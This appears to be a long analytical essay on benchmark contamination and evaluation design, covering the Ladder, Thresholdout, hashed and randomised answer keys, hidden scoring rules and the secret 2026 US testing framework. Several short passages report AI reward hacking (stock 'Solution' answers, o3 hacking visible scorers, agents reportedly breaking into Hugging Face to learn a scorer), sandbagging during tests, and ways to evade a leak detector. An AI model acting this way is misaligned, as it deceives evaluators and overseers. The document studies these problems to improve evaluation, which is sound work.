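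The finding is reassuring about ordinary reuse of a test set, but Kaggle's contestants knew that a separate set would decide the prizes, so they gained nothing by fitting the public one. Many rankings of AI models have no separate final test, so developers benefit directly from a higher public score.

### Reporting less: the Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, has the organiser ignore small gains, as a cautious contestant would. The organiser compares each new submission's score with that entrant's previous best. If the new score is better by at least a set margin, the organiser reports it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best score.

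The Ladder leaks little information because an entrant's best score can't rise very often. With a margin of one percentage point, it can rise at most 100 times between 0 and 100 per cent, however many submissions the entrant makes. The Ladder works even better against the coin-flip attack. Among 1,000 random lists, only seven or eight on average will beat all the earlier ones, so the entrant gets a new score for those at most and sees the old best score for the rest.

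With ordinary scoring, raising the number of submissions from 1,000 to 10,000 roughly triples the error this attack can cause. With the Ladder, the same increase raises the limit that Blum and Hardt prove for the error by only about 10 per cent, because that limit is proportional to (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3), where *k* is now the number of submissions and *n* is the number of labels. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later added randomness to the reports, which made the error shrink faster as the number of labels grows, at a rate of *n*^(−0.4) instead of *n*^(−1/3).

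Choosing the margin in advance is hard, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it to the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. If exactly one of the two submissions is correct on a tenth of the questions, the margin is about 0.3 points with 10,000 labels but 3.2 points on a 100-question exam. A developer who makes a real improvement of 2 points on the exam would usually not learn of it. This is a serious drawback for the small sets of difficult tasks that many AI benchmarks now use.

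The researchers tested this version on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on judging the quality of photographs. The rankings barely changed, with a few swaps among the top ten. That competition had little overfitting to begin with, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already sound. The evidence that it stops overfitting comes from the proof and the artificial attack.

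The Ladder's guarantee also assumes one account per entrant. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If a company entered 27 private variants under separate names, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, the organiser would need up to 27 times as much data. Blum and Hardt propose keeping one Ladder for each position in the ranking instead of one for each entrant, which makes extra accounts useless.

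The reusable holdout is for people who need more feedback than a best score. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout as its main procedure. An analyst has training data, and an organiser keeps a separate holdout set. For every question the analyst asks, such as how accurate a model is, Thresholdout compares the answers from the two sets. If they are close, the analyst only gets confirmation that the training figure is about right. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst gets the holdout figure with random noise added, and this uses up part of a fixed budget. The threshold is also slightly random, so the analyst can't work out exactly where it lies.

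The method of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Here, the noise limits how much any single holdout example can influence what the analyst learns. Confirming a result uses up very little of the holdout, so the analyst can ask an enormous number of questions as long as few of them expose overfitting. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that the number of permitted uses grows roughly as the square of the holdout's size, so doubling the holdout allows about four times as many.

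Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem on pure noise. They gave an imaginary analyst 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label decided by a coin flip. The analyst kept measurements that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined the best 500. The resulting model appeared to be more than 63 per cent accurate on both sets, although no model can beat 50 per cent on new examples. Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting the holdout, even with a threshold of 4 percentage points, which is lower than the proof requires. At that threshold, reported accuracies could be wrong by up to about 4 points.

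Dwork and colleagues note that any other estimate of the score can replace the training figure, so a language-model benchmark could use the same idea without access to anyone's training data. A developer might submit its system's score on the public questions, and the organiser would confirm it unless the score on the private questions was clearly different. But a narrow threshold wouldn't work with a small private set, because sampling error alone would often exceed it. If a system gets 70 per cent of 100 questions right, its score has a standard error of about 4.6 points, which is larger than the threshold in the experiment.

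### Refreshing the questions

An evaluator can also accept that questions leak and keep writing new ones. LiveBench, for example, updates its tasks every month with material from recent sources. This works well against memorised answers, but the new questions may be of the same kind as the old ones, so a developer who has learned which kinds of task the benchmark favours can keep concentrating on them. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that training tasks may closely resemble even held-out test tasks, which is again the problem of training on the test task.

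Truong and colleagues therefore want evaluators to change the mix of tasks as well as the questions. In their model, the evaluator looks for gaps in each round, for instance through users' complaints, and moves a share *ρ* of the test's weight to tasks near a gap. What the developer learned about the old mix goes out of date, so the developer never has more than about *k*/*ρ* useful observations. If *ρ* is 0.1 and each round has ten tasks, that is 100, and the limit on the loss stays at 0.36*B* instead of rising. The influence of the evaluator's original choice of tasks also fades, to about 35 per cent after ten rounds (0.9^10).

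They also give a formula for the best number of tasks per round, which balances noise against leakage:

*k*\* = *σρ*|*F*| / (√(*ρ*|*F*|) − *σ*).

With 1,000 tasks, *ρ* = 0.1 and *σ* = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, it recommends about three tasks per round, which would give each score a standard error of 17 points. This number shouldn't be taken literally, because the calculation adds the variance, which is in squared points, to a loss in ordinary points, so the answer depends on the units. If both scores and losses run from 0 to 100, the same calculation gives about 43 tasks.

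In practice, evaluators are limited by how quickly they can add good tasks. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, Stanford's large collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that replacing questions gets more expensive as models improve, because few people have the expertise to write questions the best models can't already answer and to check the answers. Evaluators must also retest older systems on each new set of questions to tell whether a lower score reflects a weaker system or harder questions.

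For some refreshed benchmarks, people deliberately write questions that the current model gets wrong, developers train a new model on them, and the cycle repeats. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof by the institute's researchers that progress under this method can stall after a few rounds. The result doesn't apply directly to benchmarks like LiveBench, whose questions aren't chosen because a particular model failed them.

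### Hashed and encrypted answers

Another compromise is to publish the questions but disguise the answers. A hash function turns any text into a string of apparently random characters. The same text always gives the same string, but there is no practical way to work backwards from the string to the text. An evaluator can publish the hash of each correct answer, and anyone can hash a system's answer to check whether the two strings match. A training set that includes the benchmark's web page will contain no readable answers.

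The weakness of hashing the answers is that anyone can guess them. On the medical exam, an attacker can hash A, B, C and D for each question and see which one matches. Recovering the whole key takes at most 300 guesses, three per question, because ruling out three options reveals the fourth. Evaluators can use a deliberately slow hash function, but at one minute per guess, the attack still takes at most five hours on one processor. Adding the question's text to each answer before hashing prevents attackers from using the same precomputed list for every question, but it doesn't stop them from guessing each answer directly.

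Hashing works much better when the answer is hard to guess, such as the name of an obscure chemical. Trying a million candidates at a minute each would take almost two years on one processor, or about 17 hours on a thousand. A language model can shorten the search to less than two hours on one processor if the correct name is among its first hundred suggestions. The answer must also have a single exact form, because a different spelling produces a different hash. That rules out essays, most computer code and any question that deserves partial credit. And because the questions are public, an expert can solve them and post the answers.

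*QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on the design of computer processors, combines several weaker protections. It restricts access to the questions and stores the answers in encrypted files that its software decrypts only in memory while grading. Unlike a hash, encryption can be reversed by anyone with the key, so this mainly keeps answers from entering training data by accident. An AI judge grades the responses, and users must run it on their own machines or through a service that promises not to train on its inputs. Some questions are kept entirely private, and developers must submit a model for testing on them before it can appear in the ranking. A large difference between a model's scores on the public and private questions would suggest that the public ones had leaked.

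### An answer key that reveals cheating

*CapBencher*, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, lets evaluators publish an answer key that is partly random. The evaluator rewrites each question so that it has several correct answers, then publishes only one of them, chosen at random. For example, a question might ask the system to calculate 7 × 8 and then add either 0 or 1. Both 56 and 57 are correct, but the key lists only one. A system that gets all the arithmetic right without having seen the key should match it about half of the time.

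A score well above 50 per cent is therefore a warning. Suppose a system scores 56 per cent on 1,000 such questions. The standard error at the 50 per cent ceiling is √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 1.6 points, so the score is 3.8 standard errors above the ceiling. A perfect but honest system would do that well by luck less than once in 10,000 tries. Testing many systems makes a lucky result more likely, but even the best of 27 perfect, honest systems would typically score only about 53 per cent.

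The alarm is much more sensitive for strong systems than for weak ones. A system that can solve every question reaches 56 per cent after memorising 12 per cent of the key. A system that can solve only 70 per cent of the questions scores 35 per cent without the key, and reaches 56 only after memorising nearly a third of it. A developer who knows about the ceiling can also avoid the alarm by using a leaked key to get exactly half of the questions right, which would make its system look like a perfect and honest one.

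The method also requires many more questions. Two systems that would have scored 80 and 84 per cent on ordinary questions score about 40 and 42 per cent with this method. The gap is half as large and the random error is larger, so the evaluator needs between six and seven times as many questions to distinguish the systems equally well.

A score above the ceiling doesn't always mean that the key has leaked, either. If the grader accepts any output that contains the listed answer, a system that replies "56 or 57" to the question about 7 × 8 gets the point whether the key lists 56 or 57. It could score 100 per cent without having seen the key, and the evaluator would have to read its answers to find the flaw in the grader.

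## Should the scoring rule be hidden or published?

An evaluator who hides the questions can also hide the scoring rule, or part of it, such as the weight of each topic or the pass mark. Companies that score people and websites often do this. According to *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), the Fair Isaac Corporation keeps its credit-scoring formula secret to make it harder to game, and Google keeps changing its secret search ranking for the same reason.

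Economists call this opacity. The argument for it has three premises:

- Developers need to know a scoring rule to game it.
- Hiding the rule keeps them from knowing it.
- The gaming that this prevents would do more harm than the secrecy does.

### Gaming a rule that nobody has read

A developer who gets scores back can exploit a scoring rule without knowing what it is. Meta could pick the most popular of its 27 Chatbot Arena variants without understanding what voters liked about it. In reinforcement learning, nobody has to look at the rule, because training reinforces whatever scores well. One model in training learned this way to answer questions with only stock openings such as "Solution".

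Other exploits are too specific to find by luck. After studying how SWE-bench Verified grades solutions, BenchJack wrote a few lines of code that mark every test as passed, and an agent is unlikely to stumble on them. METR's results for o3 fit this pattern. The model hacked far more often on tasks where it could see the scoring program, though other differences between the task sets may explain part of the gap. Still, hiding the grader's code probably prevents some gaming, mainly exploits that depend on a particular bug.

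### How long the secret lasts

People who can't see a rule try to work it out. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) quotes a warning from an early paper on gaming that "secrecy is not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from results. It also mentions a campaign that collected data from members of the public to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring system.

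A scoring rule is often easier to reconstruct than a set of answers because it contains much less information. Suppose the medical exam covers five topics with secret weights, and a developer knows from its own tests how well each of its systems does on each topic. Each total the examiner reports gives the developer an equation in the five weights. The weights must also add up to 100 per cent, so four totals from sufficiently different systems are enough to solve for all five, whereas recovering the answer key could take up to 201 submissions. The developer would need more than four totals if they were rounded or if its topic scores were rough estimates, but a few dozen should still give a good approximation of the weights.

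AI agents may also look for the rule themselves. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 mainly to learn how a scorer worked, not to take answers.

### Uncertain weights and cautious developers

Hiding the scoring rule, even temporarily, could be worthwhile if it changes what developers work on. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies an agent who has two tasks and alone knows which is easier. The agent has an incentive to concentrate on the easier task. If the agent dislikes risk, uncertainty about which task will earn more can keep the agent from doing so.

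The following numbers, which are not from their paper, illustrate the effect. A developer has ten months of work to divide between heart disease and skin disease. A month adds 6 points on heart disease or 5 on skin disease. The hospital wants both, but it can't give the harder topic more weight because it doesn't know which one that is. If it publishes a rule that adds up the two scores, the developer spends all ten months on heart disease and scores 60.

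Now the hospital announces that it will toss a coin after the work is done. One topic will count double and the other won't count at all. A developer that cares only about its average score still spends every month on heart disease, because the average is still 60. But a cautious developer, one that values a score of *s* at √*s*, chooses the number of months *h* on heart disease that maximises

½√(12*h*) + ½√(10(10 − *h*)),

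which gives *h* = 5.5.

| | Published equal weights | Hidden coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Months on heart and skin disease | 10 and 0 | 5.5 and 4.5 |
| Points gained on each | 60 and 0 | 33 and 23 |
| Final score | 60 | 65 or 45 |

The hospital gets a more balanced system, but the developer bears a risk and values the gamble only as much as a guaranteed score of 55. It would therefore need better terms to take part. Ederer and colleagues describe this tradeoff in general. They also find that in some environments, opaque schemes do better than transparent ones despite the risk, and even eliminate the loss caused by the agent's private knowledge.

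AI leaderboards often fail the condition about risk. When only first place matters, the hidden toss makes a narrow bet more attractive. If ten rivals split their time as in the table, a developer who spends all ten months on heart disease wins half of the time, scoring 120 when the coin favours that topic.

The comparison also depends on which rule is published. In the working-paper version, Meyer, Ederer and Holden compare opaque schemes with published rules that are linear, meaning each task adds points at a fixed rate. A hospital could instead publish a rule that counts only the lower of the two topic scores. The developer would then spend about 4.5 months on heart disease and 5.5 on skin disease and score 27 on each, with no gamble.

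The developer in this example knows both possible rules and the odds of each. Only the result of the coin toss is secret, so the scheme is more like a random draw of exam questions than a secret scoring rule.

### A pass mark with some luck in it

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that randomizing a decision rule can help even when the odds are public. The paper studies rules that accept or reject applicants based on a single number, which applicants can raise by spending money or effort.

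Suppose the hospital wants to buy only systems that deserve a score of at least 75. Developers can use tricks to add undeserved points, and each point costs them a twentieth of the contract's value, so they will add up to 20 points if that gets their system accepted. The table compares three published rules.

| Published rule | Wrong decisions | Effort spent on tricks |
|---|---|---|
| Accept from 75 | All systems that deserve 55 to 75 get in | Half the contract's value, on average, for those systems |
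| Accept from 95 | None | Half the contract's value, on average, for systems that deserve 75 to 95 |
| Chance of acceptance rises steadily from 0 at 65 to 100 per cent at 85 | A quarter of the systems between 65 and 85 | None |

Under the last rule, an extra point raises the chance of acceptance by 5 percentage points. That increase is worth a twentieth of the contract, the same as the point costs, so developers gain nothing by buying points. If deserved scores are evenly spread, the hospital makes a quarter as many wrong decisions under this rule as it would with a pass mark of 75. This rule also spares good developers the effort they would waste on tricks with a pass mark of 95.

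Braverman and Garg also find that, for applicants with one measured feature, both a random rule and noise in the measurement can improve accuracy. The best random rule leaves applicants with no reason to manipulate their scores, but it works because they know the odds. A developer who didn't know the odds couldn't tell that the extra points weren't worth pursuing.

The result has limits. A hospital would find it hard to defend rejecting a good system by lottery, and a safety regulator would find it even harder to defend approving a bad one. The accuracy also depends on who applies. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) points out that someone who controls which applicants turn up can cause many errors even if no applicant manipulates anything. In the example, that person could send only systems that deserve a score close to 75, where the rule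 is little better than a coin toss.

### The price of opacity

A hospital that accepts systems scoring 95 or higher relies on developers knowing that number. Suppose it keeps the pass mark secret and developers come to believe it is 94. Developers whose systems deserve between 75 and 94 raise their scores to 94, stop there, and fail. Systems that already score between 94 and 95 fail too. The hospital therefore rejects good systems across a 20-point range because the developers' estimate was one point too low.

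Ghalme and colleagues analyse this kind of failure. They call the true rule *f* and the applicants' estimate of it *f̂*, and define the price of opacity as

err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*).

The first term is the share of wrong decisions when applicants respond to their estimate of the rule, and the second is the share when they respond to the published rule. If the first is larger, the evaluator makes fewer mistakes by publishing. In the example, with deserved scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, hiding the rule raises the share of wrong decisions from zero to 20 per cent.

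Hiding the rule can also reduce errors. A hospital that accepts any system scoring 75 or more has made no allowance for gaming. If it publishes that rule, all the systems that deserve 55 to 75 get in. If it hides the rule and developers believe the pass mark is 74, they raise their scores to 74 and fail, as they should. The error falls from 20 per cent to zero. In these examples, secrecy helps the hospital that ignored gaming and hurts the one that planned for it.

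The direction of developers' errors also matters. If they think a pass mark of 95 is 96, nearly all the good systems still pass, and only developers whose systems deserve between 75 and 76 decide that reaching the mark isn't worth it. Cautious developers would therefore aim a little high. Developers in the model don't, because they treat their estimate as the true rule, so the model may overstate the harm of hiding the rule for experienced companies.

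Ghalme and colleagues prove that, under a certain condition, hiding the rule must increase the classifier's error. They find that the increase can be large, both in simulations and on a large set of real loan requests. In the loan data, secrecy particularly harmed applicants with few social connections, who had fewer people to learn the rule from. A small AI developer could be at a similar disadvantage if larger rivals learn about a secret rule through their contacts with the evaluator.

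### When publishing produces better systems

Publishing a scoring rule can destroy a useful signal and still leave the evaluator better off. In the model by Wang and colleagues, an employer wants to hire talented workers and looks at two features. One, such as education, makes workers more productive, and talented workers can improve it more easily. The other is only correlated with talent, and anyone who knows what it is can fake it with almost no effort.

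For a hospital, the useful feature could be diagnostic accuracy, and the other could be neatly formatted references, which strong developers happen to provide. While the hospital keeps its interest in references secret, it can easily pick out the strong developers, so they have little reason to work on accuracy. Once it publishes the rule, weak developers copy the formatting, and the hospital can no longer use it to identify strong ones.

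Strong developers now have to distinguish themselves through accuracy. Suppose the contract is worth 12 units of money, and each point of accuracy costs a strong developer 1 unit and a weak developer 2. A weak developer would pay for up to 6 points to win the contract, so a strong developer must improve by slightly more than 6 points, which costs it slightly more than 6 units. The hospital gets the developer it wanted and a better system.

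The developer is worse off than under secrecy, when it would have won the contract with less work. Wang and colleagues find that this conflict is common. In most cases where the employer prefers to publish, the workers prefer secrecy, although both sides gain from publishing under some conditions. If improving is only slightly easier for talented workers, everyone improves and the employer can't tell who is talented. Publishing then benefits the employer only if the useful feature raises productivity enough.

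In the model, an evaluator with a very good secret signal can have the least to lose from publishing it. The better the signal separates strong from weak candidates, the less the strong ones need to improve while it stays secret.

Publishing a scoring rule helps only if the rule has at least one part on which candidates can't easily score higher without getting better. A rule that rewards only length and formatting has no such part, so publishing it would make the scores uninformative without improving the candidates.

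### Announcing the draw before candidates respond

Ahmadi and colleagues study an evaluator who meets a long series of applicants and learns from each one. The evaluator picks a rule at random from a set and can reveal the choice before or after the applicant responds. A simplified version of one of their examples shows why the timing matters.

An employer has ten possible rules, each of which accepts a different certificate. A qualified applicant has time to earn any one of the ten. An unqualified applicant already holds one and can't get another.

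| When the employer reveals the rule | Qualified applicant's chance | Unqualified applicant's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Before applicants respond | 100% | 10% |
| After applicants respond | 10% | 10% |

Keeping the draw secret makes the test useless, because the qualified applicant no longer knows which certificate to earn.

The general result assumes an opponent who always chooses the applicant hardest to judge. If there are ten certificates and the employer hides each draw, this opponent can make the employer wrong at least half the time, even though one fixed rule would have been wrong at most a tenth of the time. If the employer reveals each draw before the applicant responds, its error rate approaches that of the best fixed rule. Ahmadi and colleagues explain that the employer and the applicants partly share interests, since qualified applicants want to show that they are qualified and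 the employer wants to see it.

That explanation assumes that applicants respond predictably to a rule. One of the proposed algorithms also accepts everyone in occasional rounds, to see applicants who have no reason to change anything. With ten rules and 1,000 applicants, this would happen about 130 times. A company that hires cheaply might tolerate that, but a regulator couldn't approve about one in eight AI systems without looking at their results.

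This finding is compatible with the success of the hidden coin toss because the developer had more time to prepare. A developer that doesn't know the outcome can use its ten months to cover both topics, as the hospital wants. An applicant with time for only one certificate can't hedge, so hiding the rule only makes the choice a matter of luck.

### What an honest candidate needs to know

Hiding the questions doesn't change how an honest candidate should prepare for the medical exam. The candidate should learn medicine, whichever 100 questions the examiners have chosen. But if the examiners hide the scoring rule, the candidate has to guess how they score answers. A candidate who thinks they reward detail will write long answers, and one who thinks they penalise errors will leave doubtful questions blank.

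The problem with hiding the scoring rule is clearest when a system can abstain. A penalty for wrong answers can't make a system answer only above a chosen level of confidence if the system isn't told the penalty. Suppose a system gives its answer a 60 per cent chance of being correct. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering gains an average of 0.2 points (0.6 − 0.4 × 1). With a penalty of 3, it loses an average of 0.6 points. If the system treats the two penalties as equally likely, answering loses 0.2 points on average, so it should abstain. That is the wrong decision if the true penalty is 1, because it depends on the penalty the system assumes, which the examiner doesn't control.

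An unannounced penalty can help compare finished systems, but it can't get a system to adjust to a particular level of risk. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, for example, Grok 4 scored much higher when the penalty was announced.

Examiners can also replace leaked questions with equivalent ones, but they can't do the same for leaked weights. If the exam's 100 questions leak, they can write 100 more about the same medical knowledge. Suppose the weights leak instead, and heart disease makes up 40 per cent of the score because 40 per cent of the hospital's patients have it. Changing that weight to 20 per cent would surprise the developers, but the exam would no longer measure how useful a system is to this hospital, and new scores wouldn't be comparable with old ones.

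Some details are easier to replace, such as the wording of an AI judge's instructions or the inputs used to check a program. These are part of the grader, which only applies the scoring rule, so an examiner can change them and still reward the same thing.

### What makes a detail risky to publish

Evaluators can therefore publish some details and withhold others. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026), two law professors who write about algorithms that make decisions about people, criticise what they call the "gaming trope". They argue that organisations often claim disclosure would lead to gaming but seldom show that the harm would outweigh the benefits. For example, one reason New York City has given for not disclosing how its school admissions lottery works is the fear that parents would game the system.

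By their account, publishing a detail can seriously increase harmful gaming only if all of these conditions hold:

- The measure is an imperfect enough stand-in for what the evaluator cares about.
- The detail concerns something that candidates can change in their favour.
- The change is worth its cost to them.
- The change raises their result without making them more deserving.

Many details about credit or hiring algorithms fail these conditions because people can't easily change their age or criminal record. AI developers can change almost everything about a system, often with little effort, so the gaming argument is stronger for AI benchmarks than for most of the systems that Cofone and Strandburg discuss. The last condition matters most, and the table shows how it applies to details of an AI evaluation.

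| Published detail | How a developer might respond | Likely to cause gaming? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for wrong answers | Train the system to abstain when unsure | No, since the evaluator wants this |
| Weight of each topic | Work harder on the heavier topics | Only if the weights don't match the topics' importance |
| How often the grader makes mistakes overall | Little, without knowing which answers it gets wrong | Rarely |
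| An AI judge's preference for long answers | Add padding | Yes |
| The inputs that check a program | Store the right outputs | Yes |

If a judge prefers long answers, the evaluator should fix that bias whether or not anyone else knows about it. Secrecy can give the evaluator time to do so, but it also makes outsiders less likely to notice the problem. BenchJack, for example, found flaws in benchmarks by searching their code. If the graders had been secret, the benchmarks' owners would have had to find those flaws themselves, with less reason to try.

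Cofone and Strandburg worry mainly that secrecy also protects the people who make the decisions. An organisation that claims to fear gaming may be hiding bias, careless design or a rule that serves its own interests. They propose that regulators start with information that candidates can't exploit, such as how often a system is wrong and for which groups. If the results differed greatly between groups, or if there were many more errors in one direction than the other, the organisation would have to explain itself or disclose more. It could show an auditor, instead of the public, any details that candidates might exploit.

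### A public rule with a hidden second grader

Tax authorities publish the tax rules but not how they choose which returns to audit. An AI evaluator can similarly publish the scoring rule, let developers practise with a public grader, and check the results with a hidden grader.

The hidden grader has to apply the same published rule as the public grader, but more carefully. If the rule gives a point for settling on the right option, the public grader could be the short program that looks for letters, and the hidden one could be a doctor who reads the answers. A system that lists all four letters would get the point from the program but not from the doctor, and honest developers wouldn't need to change anything. But if the doctor also deducts points for a cold tone, which the rule doesn't mention, the evaluator is using a secret rule again.

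*SpecBench* follows the safer design, since its hidden tests check only what the written specification requires. Sometimes the second grader doesn't need to be hidden. A sorting network that passes the full check sorts correctly, so the evaluator can publish that check without risk. Hiding the grader helps when its check covers only a sample of the possible inputs, or when the judge has weaknesses that a developer could learn.

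If a hidden grader leaks, the evaluator can replace it with new inputs or another judge and keep the same rule. To slow the leak, the evaluator can report as little as possible from the hidden grader, since developers who see both its score and the public grader's score for every entry can train against either one just as easily. For example, the evaluator might report only whether the two scores differ by more than a set amount.

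A difference between the graders doesn't prove gaming, because careful judges also disagree, as they did in *Benchmark Factory*. An evaluator can measure the normal difference on work it knows is honest. If that difference is 11 points and a new system's public score is 15 points above its hidden one, only 4 points need explaining, and some of those may be noise.

### The undisclosed US testing framework

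In 2026 the US government adopted a framework for testing the most advanced AI models and kept it secret. An executive order in June asked developers to give the government voluntary access to these models up to 30 days before release, and the administration finished the framework by the start of August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was unclear what standards companies had to meet, and that neither they nor the government had to publish results or say which companies had taken part.

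Officials also told CAISI, the government's own testing unit, to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued four federal bodies on 1 September to obtain the framework and related records. Allen (2026) presents the non-profit's side in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, arguing that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, and which customers can use them, without oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts.

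The government agreed in September to terms for handling the request, but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government listed 30 withheld records totaling 60 pages, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". For that document, the government cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal communications.

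The White House has defended the secrecy on national security grounds, saying that some tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A spokesperson added that the government wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material either. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the reviews may mainly give the government early knowledge of what new models can do in cyberattack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. But it also points out that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, and that this secrecy doesn't inspire confidence.

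Fear of gaming is a poor justification for this arrangement. Secrecy prevents gaming only if the government hides the rule from the companies it tests, and Semafor reports that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies know the criteria, they can prepare for them, while outside researchers can't check whether the criteria make sense. National security could still justify withholding some details, such as a test that shows how to attack a power grid, but it is harder to see how it would justify withholding the definition of a "covered model".

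If the companies don't know the criteria either, they face the same problem as the developers who guessed 94. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in July that the government had withheld models from the market and then allowed them back, and that nobody knew what had made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Without that information, a developer that wants to comply doesn't know what to aim for. In a later article, the institute argued that a secret evaluation can't build public trust, which it considers the main purpose of evaluating models. People who suspect that an approval was a political favour can't check. The institute accepts secrecy for details that could help attackers, but not for the whole process.

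*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests a compromise based on export controls. For decades, the US government has published the limits above which encryption or computer hardware needs a licence, but has kept its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the level of computing power or automated hacking ability that triggers a review, and keep the tests themselves secret. This is close to publishing a scoring rule while also using a second, hidden grader.

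Published limits encourage companies to stay just below them. Nvidia, for example, designed chips for China that fell just short of the limits the US set in 2022. An AI developer might avoid review by making its model worse at hacking, which also makes the model less dangerous, as the government wants. But if the model only appears worse during the test, the developer has gamed the limit, and the government would need secret tests to find out.

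## Private questions, public design and the problem of trust

If an examiner keeps the questions secret, a hospital reading the scores can't check whether the answer key is right, whether the questions cover medicine fairly, or whether a developer saw them beforehand. In their paper on public and private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a benchmark's content stays private but its design is public.

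They define the content as the questions, the answer key, the decision rule that compares outputs with the key, and the procedure that combines the results into one score. They define the design as the construct and the studies that show how well the scores reflect it.

### Four tests compared

Truong and colleagues base their approach on the SAT, the American university admissions test. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Outside specialists monitor individual questions and fairness between groups. Truong and colleagues think AI benchmarks need even stricter secrecy, because a student remembers little of an exam, while a company that runs its model on its own servers receives every question in full.

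| Test | Questions | Design | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Secret while in use | Public specifications and validation studies | College Board |
| Face Recognition Vendor Test | Secret, often even afterwards | Public protocols, error measures and reports | NIST, a US government agency |
| SEAL | Secret | Public in outline, with the details hidden | Scale AI, which also sells training data |
| HELM | Almost all public | Public, including the scoring programs | Stanford University |

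In the face recognition test, companies submit their software to NIST, which tests it on its own pictures, so the companies don't need to see them. Most AI benchmarks lack this advantage. HELM instead publishes its prompts, outputs and scores, so anyone can check its results, but any developer can also train on its questions. It withholds only a few items, such as medical ones that could identify patients.

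Using their own judgement, Truong and colleagues rate trust in NIST as high and trust in SEAL as moderate, although both hide their questions. They attribute the difference partly to NIST's more open methods and partly to its lack of a commercial stake in the results. Publishing the design may therefore not be enough to make a private test trustworthy if its owner profits from particular results.

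### Is the scoring rule content or design?

The proposal is inconsistent about scoring. Its definitions treat the decision rule and the aggregation procedure as private content, and after discussing Chatbot Arena, Truong and colleagues repeat that evaluators should keep aggregation rules private. But when they argue for public design, they list scoring criteria among the things to disclose, and their conclusion adds scoring methods. An examiner would therefore hide the penalty for wrong answers under the definitions but publish it under the conclusion.

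"Private content" includes both the questions and the scoring rule, so the distinction between content and design doesn't separate questions from scoring. Keeping content private therefore means keeping both equally secret, although a leaked rule is harder to replace than leaked questions and honest candidates need to know the rule. The economic models that Truong and colleagues cite in favour of secrecy support hiding a rule only under particular conditions.

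In their own best example, NIST publishes its scoring measures. It reports how often software wrongly matches pictures of two different people, and how often it fails to match two pictures of the same person. A vendor gains little from knowing these measures in advance. It could avoid nearly all failed matches by accepting almost every pair, but its reported rate of false matches would then rise sharply.

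The proposal makes more sense if "content" includes the questions, the answer key and the replaceable details of the grader, such as the test inputs used to check a program. The penalties, the weights and the description of what earns a point would then belong to the public design.

### The case for releasing every item

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that a public design isn't enough and that evaluators should release each question, the test conditions, every model's response and the score for each response, whenever this is legal and ethical. To show that this is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

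Evaluators can use such data to find wrong answer keys. Suppose the key to the medical exam lists B for a question whose correct answer is C. Systems that know medicine choose C and lose the point, while weak systems guess and get it about a quarter of the time. Systems that score the point on this question therefore tend to do worse on the others. The standard statistic, item discrimination, is the correlation between the score on one question and the total score on the rest. A negative or near-zero value is a warning that the key may be wrong.

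Discrimination was calculated for 567 MMLU questions and 66 models. One good question had a discrimination of 0.84, but on some others, models that did well on the rest of the test did worse than weaker models. Low discrimination doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong, so someone still has to read the question. It may be ambiguous, test a separate skill, or be so easy that every model answers it correctly.

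Item-level data can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. One task in bAbI, an older set of simple reasoning problems, states which animals fear which others and then asks, for example, what Emily the wolf is afraid of. When the questions were grouped by how models' successes and failures on them varied together, all 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. If the task measured only deduction, the answer shouldn't affect the grouping. Some models may be more likely to answer with certain animals, perhaps because wolves are commonly feared.

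Neither result would be visible in a total score. Releasing the responses also lets outsiders run a re-scoring test, which they can't do with only the published design.

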